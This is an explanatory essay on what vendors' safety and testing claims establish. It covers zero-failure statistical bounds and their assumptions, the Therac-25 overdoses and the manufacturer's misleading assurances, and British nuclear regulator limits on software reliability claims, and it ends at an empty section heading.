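# Safety claims and demonstrated limits: what vendors' assurances of testing do and do not establish

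## What a safety claim says, and what it takes to bound failure

Safety assurance means giving people grounds to trust that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. Engineers developed it for machines that can kill, such as reactors, aircraft and medical equipment. Much of it now concerns software, which fails because someone specified or wrote it wrongly, not because it wears out. AI companies publish assurances too. Most assurances come from the vendor, who knows far more about the product than the buyer does. They range from a statement that tests took place to a number that an outsider could check, and how much the buyer learns about how often the system will fail depends on where an assurance falls in that range.

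### Four things a vendor might say

Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI assistant that reads a patient's record and drafts a summary for the doctor on the ward. If the company says "we tested it", it is making a testing claim, which reports an activity. The hospital does not learn how many tests were run or what happened when one failed. Even those details might not reveal the failure rate, because much testing has another purpose. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults by trying hard and suspicious cases, from acceptance testing, which measures how often the system fails under the conditions of actual use. Fixing fifty faults is worthwhile, but it tells the hospital almost nothing about the failure rate. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed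 faults belonged to a class that each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that appears every five years would prevent ten times as many.

Or the company might tell the hospital "it meets the standard". This is process evidence, which concerns how people built and checked the system rather than how it behaves. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, point out an oddity in IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems. Each safety function gets an integrity level with a reliability figure, but nobody has to show that the software reaches that figure. Instead, the developer follows a list of recommended methods. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, accepts that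 good practice is necessary for very reliable software but finds no evidence that it is sufficient. He adds that even a process with an excellent record would only show what to expect on average, and the hospital's product may be worse than average.

"Here is our argument that it is safe" introduces a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a sample top-level claim that the hospital vendor could nearly copy: "AI System X is acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments." That sentence is a placeholder for more specific claims, and the argument depends on those. When nobody can quantify absolute safety, for example, a developer can make a marginal claim, that the system is at least as safe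 as the previous version. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) favoured explicit cases, partly because testing alone will rarely give enough evidence for high levels of dependability, so analysis has to supplement it. A safety case may include a failure rate, but it can be persuasive without one.

Finally, the company might commit to a bound on failure, which is a claim that the system fails no more than a stated proportion of the time under stated conditions. For example, it could claim with 95% confidence that version 4.2 of the assistant, when summarising adult inpatient records in the mix that this hospital produces, omits or misstates an allergy, a drug or a dose in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 summaries.

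### The parts of a bound

Each part of that sentence affects its meaning, starting with what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which concerns how often language models answer unsafely, gives three nested definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus other failures to refuse, and both of those plus gibberish. The same set of answers therefore yields three different failure rates. A hospital vendor must likewise decide whether a summary that leaves out an allergy counts as a failure when the allergy is already on the patient's wristband.

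A safety claim also needs a unit of exposure. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) lists several. A rate of failures over time suits a system that continuously controls something dangerous, while the probability of failure on demand, or pfd, suits one that acts only when called on. For a mission of fixed length, the measure is the probability of finishing without failure, and for a telephone exchange it is availability. For the assistant, the natural demand is one summary, but a patient's stay may produce twenty. If each has a 3 in 10,000 chance of a serious error, the patient has about a 6 in 1,000 chance of at least one.

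The operational profile is the mix of inputs and conditions that the system meets in real use, with their frequencies. The number and the confidence level complete the claim, and they should be stated together because anyone can quote a smaller number by accepting less confidence in it. Zhao gives a model claim with all these parts for a customer-support system: accept a named version for one billing-dispute conversation only if the 95% upper bound on failures of severity 3 or worse is below 2.5%, for a stated population of customers, within a stated period and stated limits on change. The 2.5% is hypothetical, but the claim is specific enough that two assessors would judge the system against the same criterion, even if they disagreed about whether it had been met.

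### From clean tests to a number

Suppose that each use of the assistant fails with the same unknown probability p, and that one failure makes another no more or less likely. A single test passes with probability 1 − p, so n tests in a row pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long clean run would be a surprise. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the surprise has a probability of exactly 5%:

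(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. Hence

p ≈ 3/n

Doctors have long used this rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or no complications, and recommended it for more than 30 patients. At 99% confidence, the 3 in 3/n becomes 4.6, which gives Littlewood's figure of about 4,600 failure-free demands to support a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000. The method still works when some tests fail, but one failure in n tests raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

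If the assistant passes all 10,000 of its tests, the upper bound on its serious failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If hospitals together use it a million times a day, the evidence is compatible with up to about 300 serious failures daily. The company can truthfully advertise 10,000 tests without a single failure, even though the same tests do not rule out about 300 failures a day.

The 300 is an upper bound, and the true figure might be 20, or zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that upper 95% bounds, which people use to be conservative, can backfire when they feed into later predictions and decisions. For example, a hospital group would be misusing the bound as a forecast if it hired staff to correct 300 summaries a day.

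The 95% describes how reliable the method is. A tester who computed such bounds for many systems would be right at least 19 times in 20. Ladkin and Littlewood describe it more loosely, as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software has the property, but strictly, a probability about one particular product requires some prior belief about that product. Littlewood uses a simple Bayesian argument to derive a probability of this kind: after a system has run for some period without failure, it has about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. So after ten thousand summaries without a failure, the chance that the next ten thousand will also be free of failures is only about even, and the chance for the next million is lower still.

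A lower ceiling on the failure rate requires many more tests. To show at most one failure a day at a million daily uses, the company needs three million tests without a failure. A target of one failure in a billion hours, as for airliner flight controls, would take three billion failure-free hours. Measuring a rate takes more tests than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, with a standard error a tenth of that size, takes about ten million runs of a language model. They also found a way to reduce that number. On families of school arithmetic problems with interchangeable names and numbers, failures clustered around certain inputs. For one family, about 82% of the errors of the model gpt-oss-20b came when a particular fraction was 2/7. So they sampled the failure-prone inputs heavily and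 then weighted the results back to the original mix, which in the best case cut the number of runs by a factor of 156. The method works for school arithmetic because the original mix is known exactly and the right answers are available, but hospital records provide neither.

A good report of a test with no failures can be short. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) concerns software that turns plain English into a formal engineering notation. All 604 test cases ended without errors. The paper concludes that the failure rate is below about 0.5%, at 95% confidence, for cases drawn from the tested mixture of prompts and four models. It explicitly states that this bound does not cover arbitrary input.

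### What the formula assumes

That denial matters because 3/n rests on four assumptions, and a vendor can break any of them without noticing.

The tests have to be a fair sample of real use. If 1 record in 20 is a scanned handwritten chart, the tests included none, and the assistant gets 1 in 10 of those charts wrong, then it fails on 1 use in 200, or 5,000 times a day, despite passing every test. Zhao cites a real example from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another, so changing only the assumed mix of the two substantially changed its inferred reliability. A children's hospital therefore cannot rely on a failure bound established in a geriatric ward. How closely the sample must match real use is contentious. Ladkin (2015), in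 *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, insists that the past and future distributions of inputs be identical, and he gives a persuasive example. Some software has a maintenance mode that one unusual combination of inputs switches on, and in that mode it routinely fails at its normal job. If a new user's inputs differ from the old records only by including that combination, the user will see failures that the records gave no reason to expect.

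A lack of independence between tests is harder to notice. Suppose the company made its 10,000 tests by taking 100 patient records and rewording the request 100 ways for each. If the assistant tends to get a given record right or wrong whatever the wording, the company has something closer to 100 independent tests than 10,000. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3 in 100, or 30,000 failures a day. Repeating a test is still useful, because a language model can answer the same prompt well one time and badly the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) records unsafe answers in about 5.5% of runs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of words. The estimates started near zero with few repeats and settled only after a moderate number. But repeats show how the assistant behaves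 on that prompt, and the hospital has thousands of other records. Independence can also fail when an assistant carries memory from one task to the next, because an early error can cause later ones. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach* excludes such workflows for that reason.

The oracle, the means by which a tester decides whether an output was correct, has to catch the failures. If reviewers notice a random half of the bad summaries, a clean test result bounds only the failures they would notice, and the bound on all failures doubles to 6 in 10,000. If they notice a tenth, it is 3 in 1,000. If they never notice one type of error, such as a missing allergy, because they read the summary without opening the patient's record, no number of tests can bound that error. Zhao lists the known weaknesses of using a second language model as the judge: it may favour an answer for its position,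 its length, or its resemblance to the judge's own writing. Several such judges can agree with one another and still share the bias.

The system must also stay the same. Suppose that test number 6,000 fails, the company fixes the fault, and the remaining 4,000 tests pass. Littlewood and Strigini object to reporting this as 10,000 tests with no known faults outstanding, because a bad repair can make software worse, and the earlier tests don't limit how much worse. Littlewood describes the conservative course, which is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the tests since the repair. That gives 4,000 clean tests and a bound of 7.5 in 10,000. For an AI service, the parts that must not change include the model's weights, the standing instructions, the documents it can look up, the filters, and the routing of requests between models. Vendors change some of these often, and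 a hospital may never hear about it.

Some engineers think it is a mistake to bound software failure this way. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that software rarely has a constant probability of failure. They imagine a program with a counter that overflows at 65,536. It runs correctly 65,535 times, which by the formula supports a bound of about 5 in 100,000, but it always fails on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for about 35,000 hours without failure before failing on the first leap day it meets.

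These objections are fair, but they apply to careless uses of the formula. The counter breaks the assumption that each run starts from the same state, and the calendar breaks the assumption that the tests resemble future use. Ladkin and Littlewood demand proof of both assumptions. They describe a client with 100 million failure-free hours of an operating system, and conclude that the arithmetic almost certainly does not apply because nobody could show that the same inputs will recur. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* also rejects relaxing the conditions slightly in exchange for slightly less confidence, since software behaves discontinuously. Zhao is more hopeful, and points to conservative methods for uncertain profiles and correlated tests. Daniels and Tudor do establish that the assumptions matter as much as the number of tests, and that a vendor who publishes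 3/n without defending them has shown very little. However, their objections do not make it possible to derive a failure rate from process evidence.

### Limits that do not come from counting

A bound can also come from proof or from physics. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. If the proof is sound, the program cannot violate that specification on any input, tested or not. Littlewood gives three reasons for caution: proofs contain mistakes, the method works only for programs of limited size and complexity, and the specification may fail to capture what people needed. The third matters most here, because no one has a formal specification of a good patient summary. But the company could try to prove something narrower about the ordinary code around the model, for instance that no prescription leaves the system without a doctor's signature.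 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes a similar view of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It includes proofs about AI-written code and containment among the promising techniques, but describes current methods for quantitative guarantees as neither common nor practical for frontier systems.

A physical barrier works differently, by limiting the consequences of failure. If the assistant receives records over a link that can carry data in only one direction, it cannot alter a record, whatever text it produces, so nobody needs to estimate how often it would try. The barrier does not improve the summaries, and somebody still has to verify that the link is there and that no second cable bypasses it.

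Counting failures and proving correctness can support each other. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a complex channel that does the work and a second channel, simple enough that it might be perfect, that only has to bring the system to a safe state when the complex one goes wrong. For the hospital, the simple channel might compare the allergy list in the record with the one in the summary and withhold the summary if they differ, so that the doctor reads the record instead. If the assistant drops an allergy in 3 of 10,000 summaries and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the checker has any flaw, the chance that a bad summary gets through is at most 3 in a million. This bound assumes that the assistant's errors are independent of whether the checker is flawed. Littlewood finds this more plausible than independence between the failures of two complex programs,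 an assumption that experiments have contradicted.

Two qualifications apply. The 3 in a million is an average over ignorance: most probably the checker is perfect and no such failures get through, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that it is flawed and, at worst, stops none of the 300 a day. Shared causes also need a term of their own. If C is the probability that something defeats both channels at once, such as a nurse typing the allergy under the wrong heading, and P_A and P_B are the other two probabilities, the total becomes

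C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

With the chapter's illustrative values of 1 in 100,000 for C and 1 in 1,000 for each of the others, the total is 1.1 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from C.

### Claims that outsiders can check

Another advantage of the claim "No prescription leaves the system without a doctor's signature" is that a single unsigned prescription would refute it. It is a published constraint, which is a limit on behaviour that the vendor states publicly and precisely enough for an outsider to find it broken. No event could refute "Designed with patient safety in mind". Claims about rates fall in between, because refuting one takes many observations. If the assistant's true rate of bad summaries is 3 in 10,000, a hospital that audits 10,000 summaries will find four or more bad ones about a third of the time, so finding four would not show that the true rate is higher. The hospital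 would find eight or more only about 1% of the time, so that result would give it grounds for a serious complaint.

Outsiders can't check a safety claim, however precise, without the materials behind it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants, which are prompts built to get round its safeguards. To evaluate that claim, an outsider needs the prompts, the written principles behind the model's training, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model. Typically the developer withholds the prompts and the scoring rules are missing, so an outsider can only take the apparent 99% bound on trust.

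A vendor has commercial reasons to say only that its product was tested, since that claim costs little to make and is almost impossible to falsify. If the vendor publishes a number, buyers can compare it with rivals' numbers, and it may be used against the vendor in a lawsuit, while a competitor that publishes nothing looks no worse to buyers who cannot judge quality. The National Research Council observed that when buyers cannot tell good software from bad, overall quality can decline. It recommended explicit claims backed by evidence open to inspection.

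Vendors can also have good reasons to withhold failure rates or test details. RTCA, the US body behind the avionics software standard DO-178C, gave no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because it had no confidence in the results of the available methods. A company that shares that doubt can honestly decline to publish a failure rate. The hospital vendor may have no lawful way to see enough patient records to learn the operational profile, and one figure for all hospitals would mislead most of them. Publishing a full set of successful attacks would help attackers. But a company in any of these positions can still disclose the version it tested, the number of tests, how it chose them, who judged the results and how many failed, so that the hospital can calculate the observed failure rate itself.

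## The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine: a manufacturer's assurances after accidents

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died of complications. Its state-owned manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), repeatedly told hospitals that the machine could not have caused such injuries, and it gave numerical estimates of the machine's safety. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, letters and the files of US and Canadian regulators.

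### The machine and its 1983 safety analysis

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing the electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much electron current, because the filter that evened out the X-ray beam also absorbed much of it. A turntable moved the target and filter into the beam's path for X-ray treatment, and magnets that spread the beam to a safe concentration for electron treatment. In a third position, it held a mirror that let staff aim with ordinary light while the beam stayed off. The basic hazard was that a powerful beam could fire with the turntable in the wrong position. Manufacturers had traditionally guarded against this with interlocks, electromechanical devices that keep the beam off unless the equipment is in position. AECL replaced many of these with software checks.

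One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the code of an older machine. AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if those hours resembled hospital treatment and included no dangerous failures, they would show with 95% confidence only that the rate of dangerous failures was below about one per 900 hours.

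In March 1983, AECL, the Therac-25's manufacturer, drew up a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a dangerous event to the combinations of causes that could produce it, with a probability for each. AECL gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 100 billion, and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, but justified neither number. If the first was a rate per hour, all eleven Therac-25s ever installed would have to run day and night for about three million years without that failure to demonstrate it.

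The assumptions behind the analysis explain how the numbers could be so small. AECL stated that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and the analysis excluded any that remained. It attributed computer errors to faulty components and random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. At best, the numbers estimated how often a computer running a perfect program would fail, although the program was now responsible for most of the machine's safety.

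After the accidents, AECL did a new analysis and gave software events a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, based on the software's past performance. If the 1983 figures were also hourly, its estimated rate of wrong-energy errors had risen ten-million-fold. In *Safety Analysis of the Therac-25*, Leveson and Turner (1993) doubt this number too, because AECL applied it to every kind of software error, which they compare to assigning one failure rate to everything that can go wrong with a car.

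### What AECL told the hospitals

In June 1985 a woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat during treatment, and she later lost the use of her arm. The hospital's physicist estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a typical dose is around 200. He asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later AECL's engineers told him it could not. AECL did not investigate, even after the patient sued in November.

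Seven weeks after the Marietta overdose, the machine at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped repeatedly and displayed "no dose". The operator kept pressing the key to proceed, which was normal practice. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL could not reproduce the fault, but suspected one of the three small switches that reported the turntable's position to the computer. It redesigned the signal so that the computer could still read the position if one switch failed, and added a software check on the switches. AECL then told hospitals that its analysis of the hazard rate showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100,000). It also told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be firm about the cause of the accident.

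Leveson and Turner guess that AECL reached the 100,000-fold figure by multiplying the failure probability of a switch by those of other safeguards. For example, if a switch fails once in 100,000 treatments, and an accident now requires two such independent failures instead of one, that kind of accident becomes roughly 100,000 times rarer. But accidents with other causes remain as common as before. If switches caused 1 overdose in 100 and software caused the other 99, the redesign would prevent about 1% of overdoses. Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the Hamilton accident, in which case the redesign did not address its cause.

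That number influenced the staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, whose machine had received the modifications in September. In December a patient there developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff considered many explanations, and even X-rayed her heating pad to see if its wires matched the stripes. When they asked AECL, it replied with two pages of technical reasons why no malfunction or operator error could have caused the damage. It added that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had investigated the Hamilton injury only months before. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. Its physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed the accelerator could have malfunctioned, given an improvement of five orders of magnitude.

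In March 1986 a patient in Tyler, Texas, received perhaps 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the fault. One reportedly told the hospital that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient, and the engineers suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. An independent firm found no electrical problem, and the hospital resumed treatments on 7 April. Four days later a second patient received an overdose and died within three weeks.

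This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could trigger the fault at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the data had to be typed fast. AECL measured 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam.

### How the software produced an overdose

The Tyler overdoses happened like this:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, although the prescription was for electrons. She filled in the rest of the screen and reached the command line, at which point the software registered the entry as complete.
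2. The software chose beam settings for X-rays and began adjusting the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds. It checked for changes to the prescription only while setting the first magnet.
3. The operator noticed her mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line, all within the eight seconds.
4. A separate part of the software used the new entry to put the turntable in the electron position, while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The software had no check that the two agreed.
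5. The screen showed the corrected prescription and "beam ready". The operator turned on the beam, and the patient received a highly concentrated dose.

The radiation was intense enough to overwhelm the chambers that measured the dose. In the March accident the display showed 6 units delivered out of 202, so the patient appeared to have received too little. It also showed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, AECL had expected such messages only during its own development work. The machine treated the fault as minor and let the operator continue by pressing a single key, and she gave the patient a second dose. The intercom was broken and the video monitor unplugged, so she could not tell that he was already getting up to find help.

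Hospitals could use the machine for a long time without encountering this fault. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years before it did. Fast editing triggered the error, so a tester who typed slowly would never have found it. The clinic's operator became more likely to trigger it as she gained experience and typed faster.

A different fault caused a second accident at Yakima in January 1987, injuring a patient who was due to receive 86 rads and received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000. While preparing a treatment, the software ran a set-up routine several hundred times. Each run added 1 to a counter, and any value other than zero made the software check the turntable. The counter could go no higher than 255, so on every 256th run it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. If the operator pressed "set" at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable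 still in the mirror position. Daniels and Tudor's imaginary program also had an overflowing counter. AECL repaired the fault by assigning the variable a fixed value other than zero.

### The same error on the Therac-20

AECL had earlier worked with a French company, CGR, on the Therac-20, and reused some of that machine's software in the Therac-25. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same error. He already knew that whenever a new class of students began using the machine, its fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and that it then worked normally for months. He found that the students' unusual ways of editing the screen were triggering the same bug.

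Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam. When the software set up the machine wrongly, these circuits kept the beam off, and the hospital only had to replace fuses. AECL could therefore learn very little from a good record on the Therac-20 about how the same code would behave without the circuits. Leveson (2017) concludes in *The Therac-25* that software is safe or unsafe only in a particular system, so reusing code from a safe machine does not make the next one safe.

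### What regulators required

Before AECL could sell the Therac-25 in the United States, the FDA required only a pre-market notification, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on sale. In Canada, a 1971 law gave officials power to ensure the safety of devices that emit radiation, but Leveson and Turner describe no Canadian review before sale.

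Canadian officials reacted first, asking AECL after the Hamilton accident for an independent device to verify the turntable's position. A consultant and the clinic's lawyer asked for the same thing, but AECL did not install one. The officials also wanted dose-rate faults to end the treatment, so that operators could no longer press a key to continue. AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. The FDA classified the recall that followed the accident as Class II, which covers cases where any harm is likely to be temporary or the chance of serious harm is remote.

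The Tyler accidents changed the FDA's position. AECL had written to hospitals telling them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The FDA rejected the letter because it described neither the defect nor the danger. In May 1986 the FDA declared the machine defective and demanded a corrective action plan. AECL submitted one in June and revised it five times over the next 13 months in response to the FDA's questions. When the FDA asked for a test plan, AECL replied that it had no single plan, because it had exercised the hardware and software "separately and together over many years". AECL also claimed that its proposed changes improved safety by many orders of magnitude. Late in the process, it sent test data that appeared to show the Tyler repair did not work, then explained that a technician had filled in the form wrongly.

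AECL had not yet installed its planned changes when the second Yakima accident happened, and its quality assurance manager maintained that the changes would have prevented it. But the FDA no longer accepted that software alone could keep the machine safe. In February 1987, it asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment with the Therac-25, and Canada did the same. The recommendation remained in effect until August.

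The final plan of July 1987 added several physical safeguards. A circuit independent of the software shut off the beam after a single pulse above a fixed threshold, whereas the old software had waited for three high readings. A sensor on the turntable showed operators its exact position, as the Canadians had asked in 1985. Another interlock ensured that the target and filter were in place for X-rays. After a later safety analysis, AECL also added interlocks for beam spreading and energy selection, because a consultant who inspected the code for those functions could not vouch for it with high confidence.

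The single-pulse circuit stops the beam after an excessive pulse and before the next one, whichever software error caused it. But the new safeguards also needed checking. The FDA found that AECL's description of the turntable interlock had confused high and low signals, and it questioned the position sensor's reliability.

### Why people believed the assurances

Hospitals had little evidence to contradict AECL. Each knew mainly about its own patients, and AECL told both Yakima and Tyler that it knew of no similar injuries elsewhere. Until 1990, US law did not require hospitals to report incidents to manufacturers or the FDA. Congressional auditors found that the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Operators also had reasons to trust the machine. One testified that her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that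 she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. Error messages were routine, and almost all were harmless. One clinic had about 40 dose-rate faults on some days.

Leveson particularly blames probability estimates, and she thinks nobody can put meaningful probabilities on specific software flaws. She writes that in every software accident she studied over 30 years, someone had used a probability estimate to persuade decision makers that the accident could not happen. But these cases include only systems that had accidents, so they do not show how often such estimates were right. The Therac-25 is also a poor test of measured bounds, because AECL did not derive its 1983 figures from observed failures.

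Leveson prefers the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, which accepts only verifiable facts as evidence and bars predicted probabilities. Her best argument for it is a count of failures. The Navy had been losing a submarine every three years on average, and in the 54 years after it created the programme in 1963 it lost none that the programme covered. At the old rate it would have lost about 18, so luck is not a plausible explanation, although the programme's rules on evidence may not be the only reason for the improvement.

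Leveson and Turner object just as strongly to blaming the accidents on a software bug. Fixing the editing error would not have fixed the counter error, and nobody has established which faults caused the overdoses at Marietta and Hamilton or the first one at Yakima. Leveson and Turner also blame poor engineering practice, the removal of interlocks, unrealistic risk estimates and AECL's failure to follow up reports. Ed Miller, an FDA official who worked on the case, wrote in 1987 that he would not be surprised if more software errors appeared, but he was confident that the added hardware and software safeguards would prevent catastrophic consequences.

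## Reactor protection software: a regulator that limits what may be claimed

AECL put the chance of one kind of computer error in the Therac-25 at 1 in 100 billion and never justified the figure. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British reactors, limits such claims. It treats 1 failure in 10,000 demands as the best that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system. Designers who need more protection have to add a second system.

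### What a protection system does

A reactor's control system keeps it running normally. Its protection system monitors measurements such as temperature and pressure, and shuts the reactor down if they become dangerous. Since months may pass between demands on the protection system, engineers state its reliability as a probability of failure on demand (pfd).

The pfd is also useful for calculating the plant's risk. If a fault that requires a shutdown occurs once every 10 years, and the protection system has a pfd of 1 in 10,000, then the system will fail to respond to such a fault once in 100,000 years on average. British law makes the plant's operator primarily responsible for its safety. The operator must show in a safety case that the risks are below set limits, and that reducing them further would cost grossly more than the benefit.

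A program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) explains to the British government's advisers on nuclear safety why it still makes sense to use probabilities. Nobody knows exactly what state the reactor will be in at the next demand. Nobody knows which untested inputs would cause a failure either, because engineers who knew would fix the fault. And engineers sometimes decide that a combination of inputs is impossible and design nothing to handle it. The Ariane 5 rocket failed that way, when software from the Ariane 4 met launch conditions its designers had not planned for.

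### How much a company may claim

ONR sets out its limits in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors that engineers know as TAG 046. The December 2023 issue made no technical changes to the previous one, and ONR plans its next major review for December 2026.

The first limit is a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 3 × 10⁻¹, or three failures in every ten demands. Anyone who claims better than that has to go through ONR's full procedure for justifying software. ONR chose this limit so that claims of about 1 in 10, the weakest that the IEC 61508 standard covers, would clearly need justification too.

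The second limit is 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Between the two limits, the claim ONR will accept depends on how much the plant's safety relies on the system, and it relies most on Class 1 systems.

| Class of system | Claim that ONR accepts initially | Best claim with a stronger case | Failure-free tests to support the best claim at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 |
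| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 460 |

The last column follows from the zero-failure formula given earlier. Demonstrating a pfd of 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 failure-free tests at 99% confidence, 30,000 at 95% and 7,000 at 50%. ONR wants 95% to 99% confidence when a company justifies a safety system. For the plant's overall risk analysis, analysts usually use best estimates, at 50% confidence, and there ONR may accept a figure below 10⁻⁴. The safety justification and the risk analysis can therefore give different figures for the same system without contradicting each other.

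A company might try to get round the limits by combining several low-integrity systems. On paper, four systems that each fail once in ten demands give a combined pfd of 1 in 10,000, and none of them would face the checks for a class 1 system. ONR tells inspectors to allow such systems a total credit of only about 1 in 10 in any one sequence of faults. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2022), a Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software report agreed by experts from eleven organisations in nine countries, gives the same four-system example as something regulators should not allow.

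The figure of 10⁻⁴ is a judgement about the state of software engineering, not a calculation from first principles. ONR allows that better techniques may justify a lower figure. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software is slightly less strict, advising "extreme caution" with claims below 10⁻⁴. Littlewood and colleagues concluded only that the reliability people can demonstrate for software is "quite modest", and that safety cases should not depend on more than that.

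Littlewood rejects a hard limit of this kind, though he is sometimes credited with one. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, call it absurd to apply the same limit to every system. A nuclear protection system can in principle consist of a few lines of code with no operating system, while air traffic control depends on huge networks of interacting programs. They argue that the achievable claim depends on the system and on the evidence that can be collected about it. They are right that one figure cannot suit every system, but a fixed limit has a practical advantage for a regulator, because designers know from the start how much protection they can expect from software and can plan the rest of the plant around it.

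A regulator has reason to refuse a claim of 1 in 100,000 even if a company runs 460,000 tests without a failure. Computers are now cheap and fast enough for such long test runs, but as Littlewood and Strigini point out, other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the oracle recognises every failure. Suppose an assessor is 97% sure that the simulated faults resemble real ones. Unless she has some other reason to trust the system, no number of clean tests can make her 99% sure of any bound, because she cannot be surer of the result than of the assumption behind it.

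### The two legs of the case

ONR asks for two largely separate bodies of evidence, which it calls legs. The first, production excellence, is evidence about the development process. The developer must follow current standards, run a modern quality management system, and test every function of the system. People who did not write the specification or design the system must check the result against the specification, and later show that it works with the plant on site. ONR gives 12 months as an example of how long a class 1 protection system might run on site before active commissioning.

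If an assessment finds gaps in the process, the company must carry out compensating activities aimed at those gaps. For example, if a manufacturer kept poor records of its module tests, someone might repeat the tests.

In the second leg, independent confidence building, a team independent of the supplier examines the finished software. Its methods should preferably differ from the supplier's, since the same tool is likely to miss the same faults twice. For a class 1 system, the team needs the source code for static analysis, which looks for errors without running the software. It also assesses the whole test programme. A buyer that cannot get the source code for a less critical device must show ONR that it made a reasonable effort to do so.

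ONR has a particularly good rule about faults that the second team finds. It treats a significant number of them as evidence against the production process, because the developer was supposed to have removed them already. A vendor might instead present a long list of corrected faults as proof of thorough checking. Under ONR's rule, the company has to re-examine the process for similar errors and repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence in the corrected system.

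Most of this evidence does not involve probabilities. ONR wants the case for software to be mainly deterministic, based on analysis, standards and sound engineering, with numerical methods in support. But it "highly recommends" statistical testing. Testers draw simulated demands at random according to the operational profile and use the results to bound the probability of failure on demand. British inspectors used to be more sceptical. In 1998 Littlewood and colleagues reported that the inspectorate did not consider any such numerical demonstration well enough proven to be definitive. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* credits the university's research with a major part in ONR's recommendation.

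### What the tests cost and what they find

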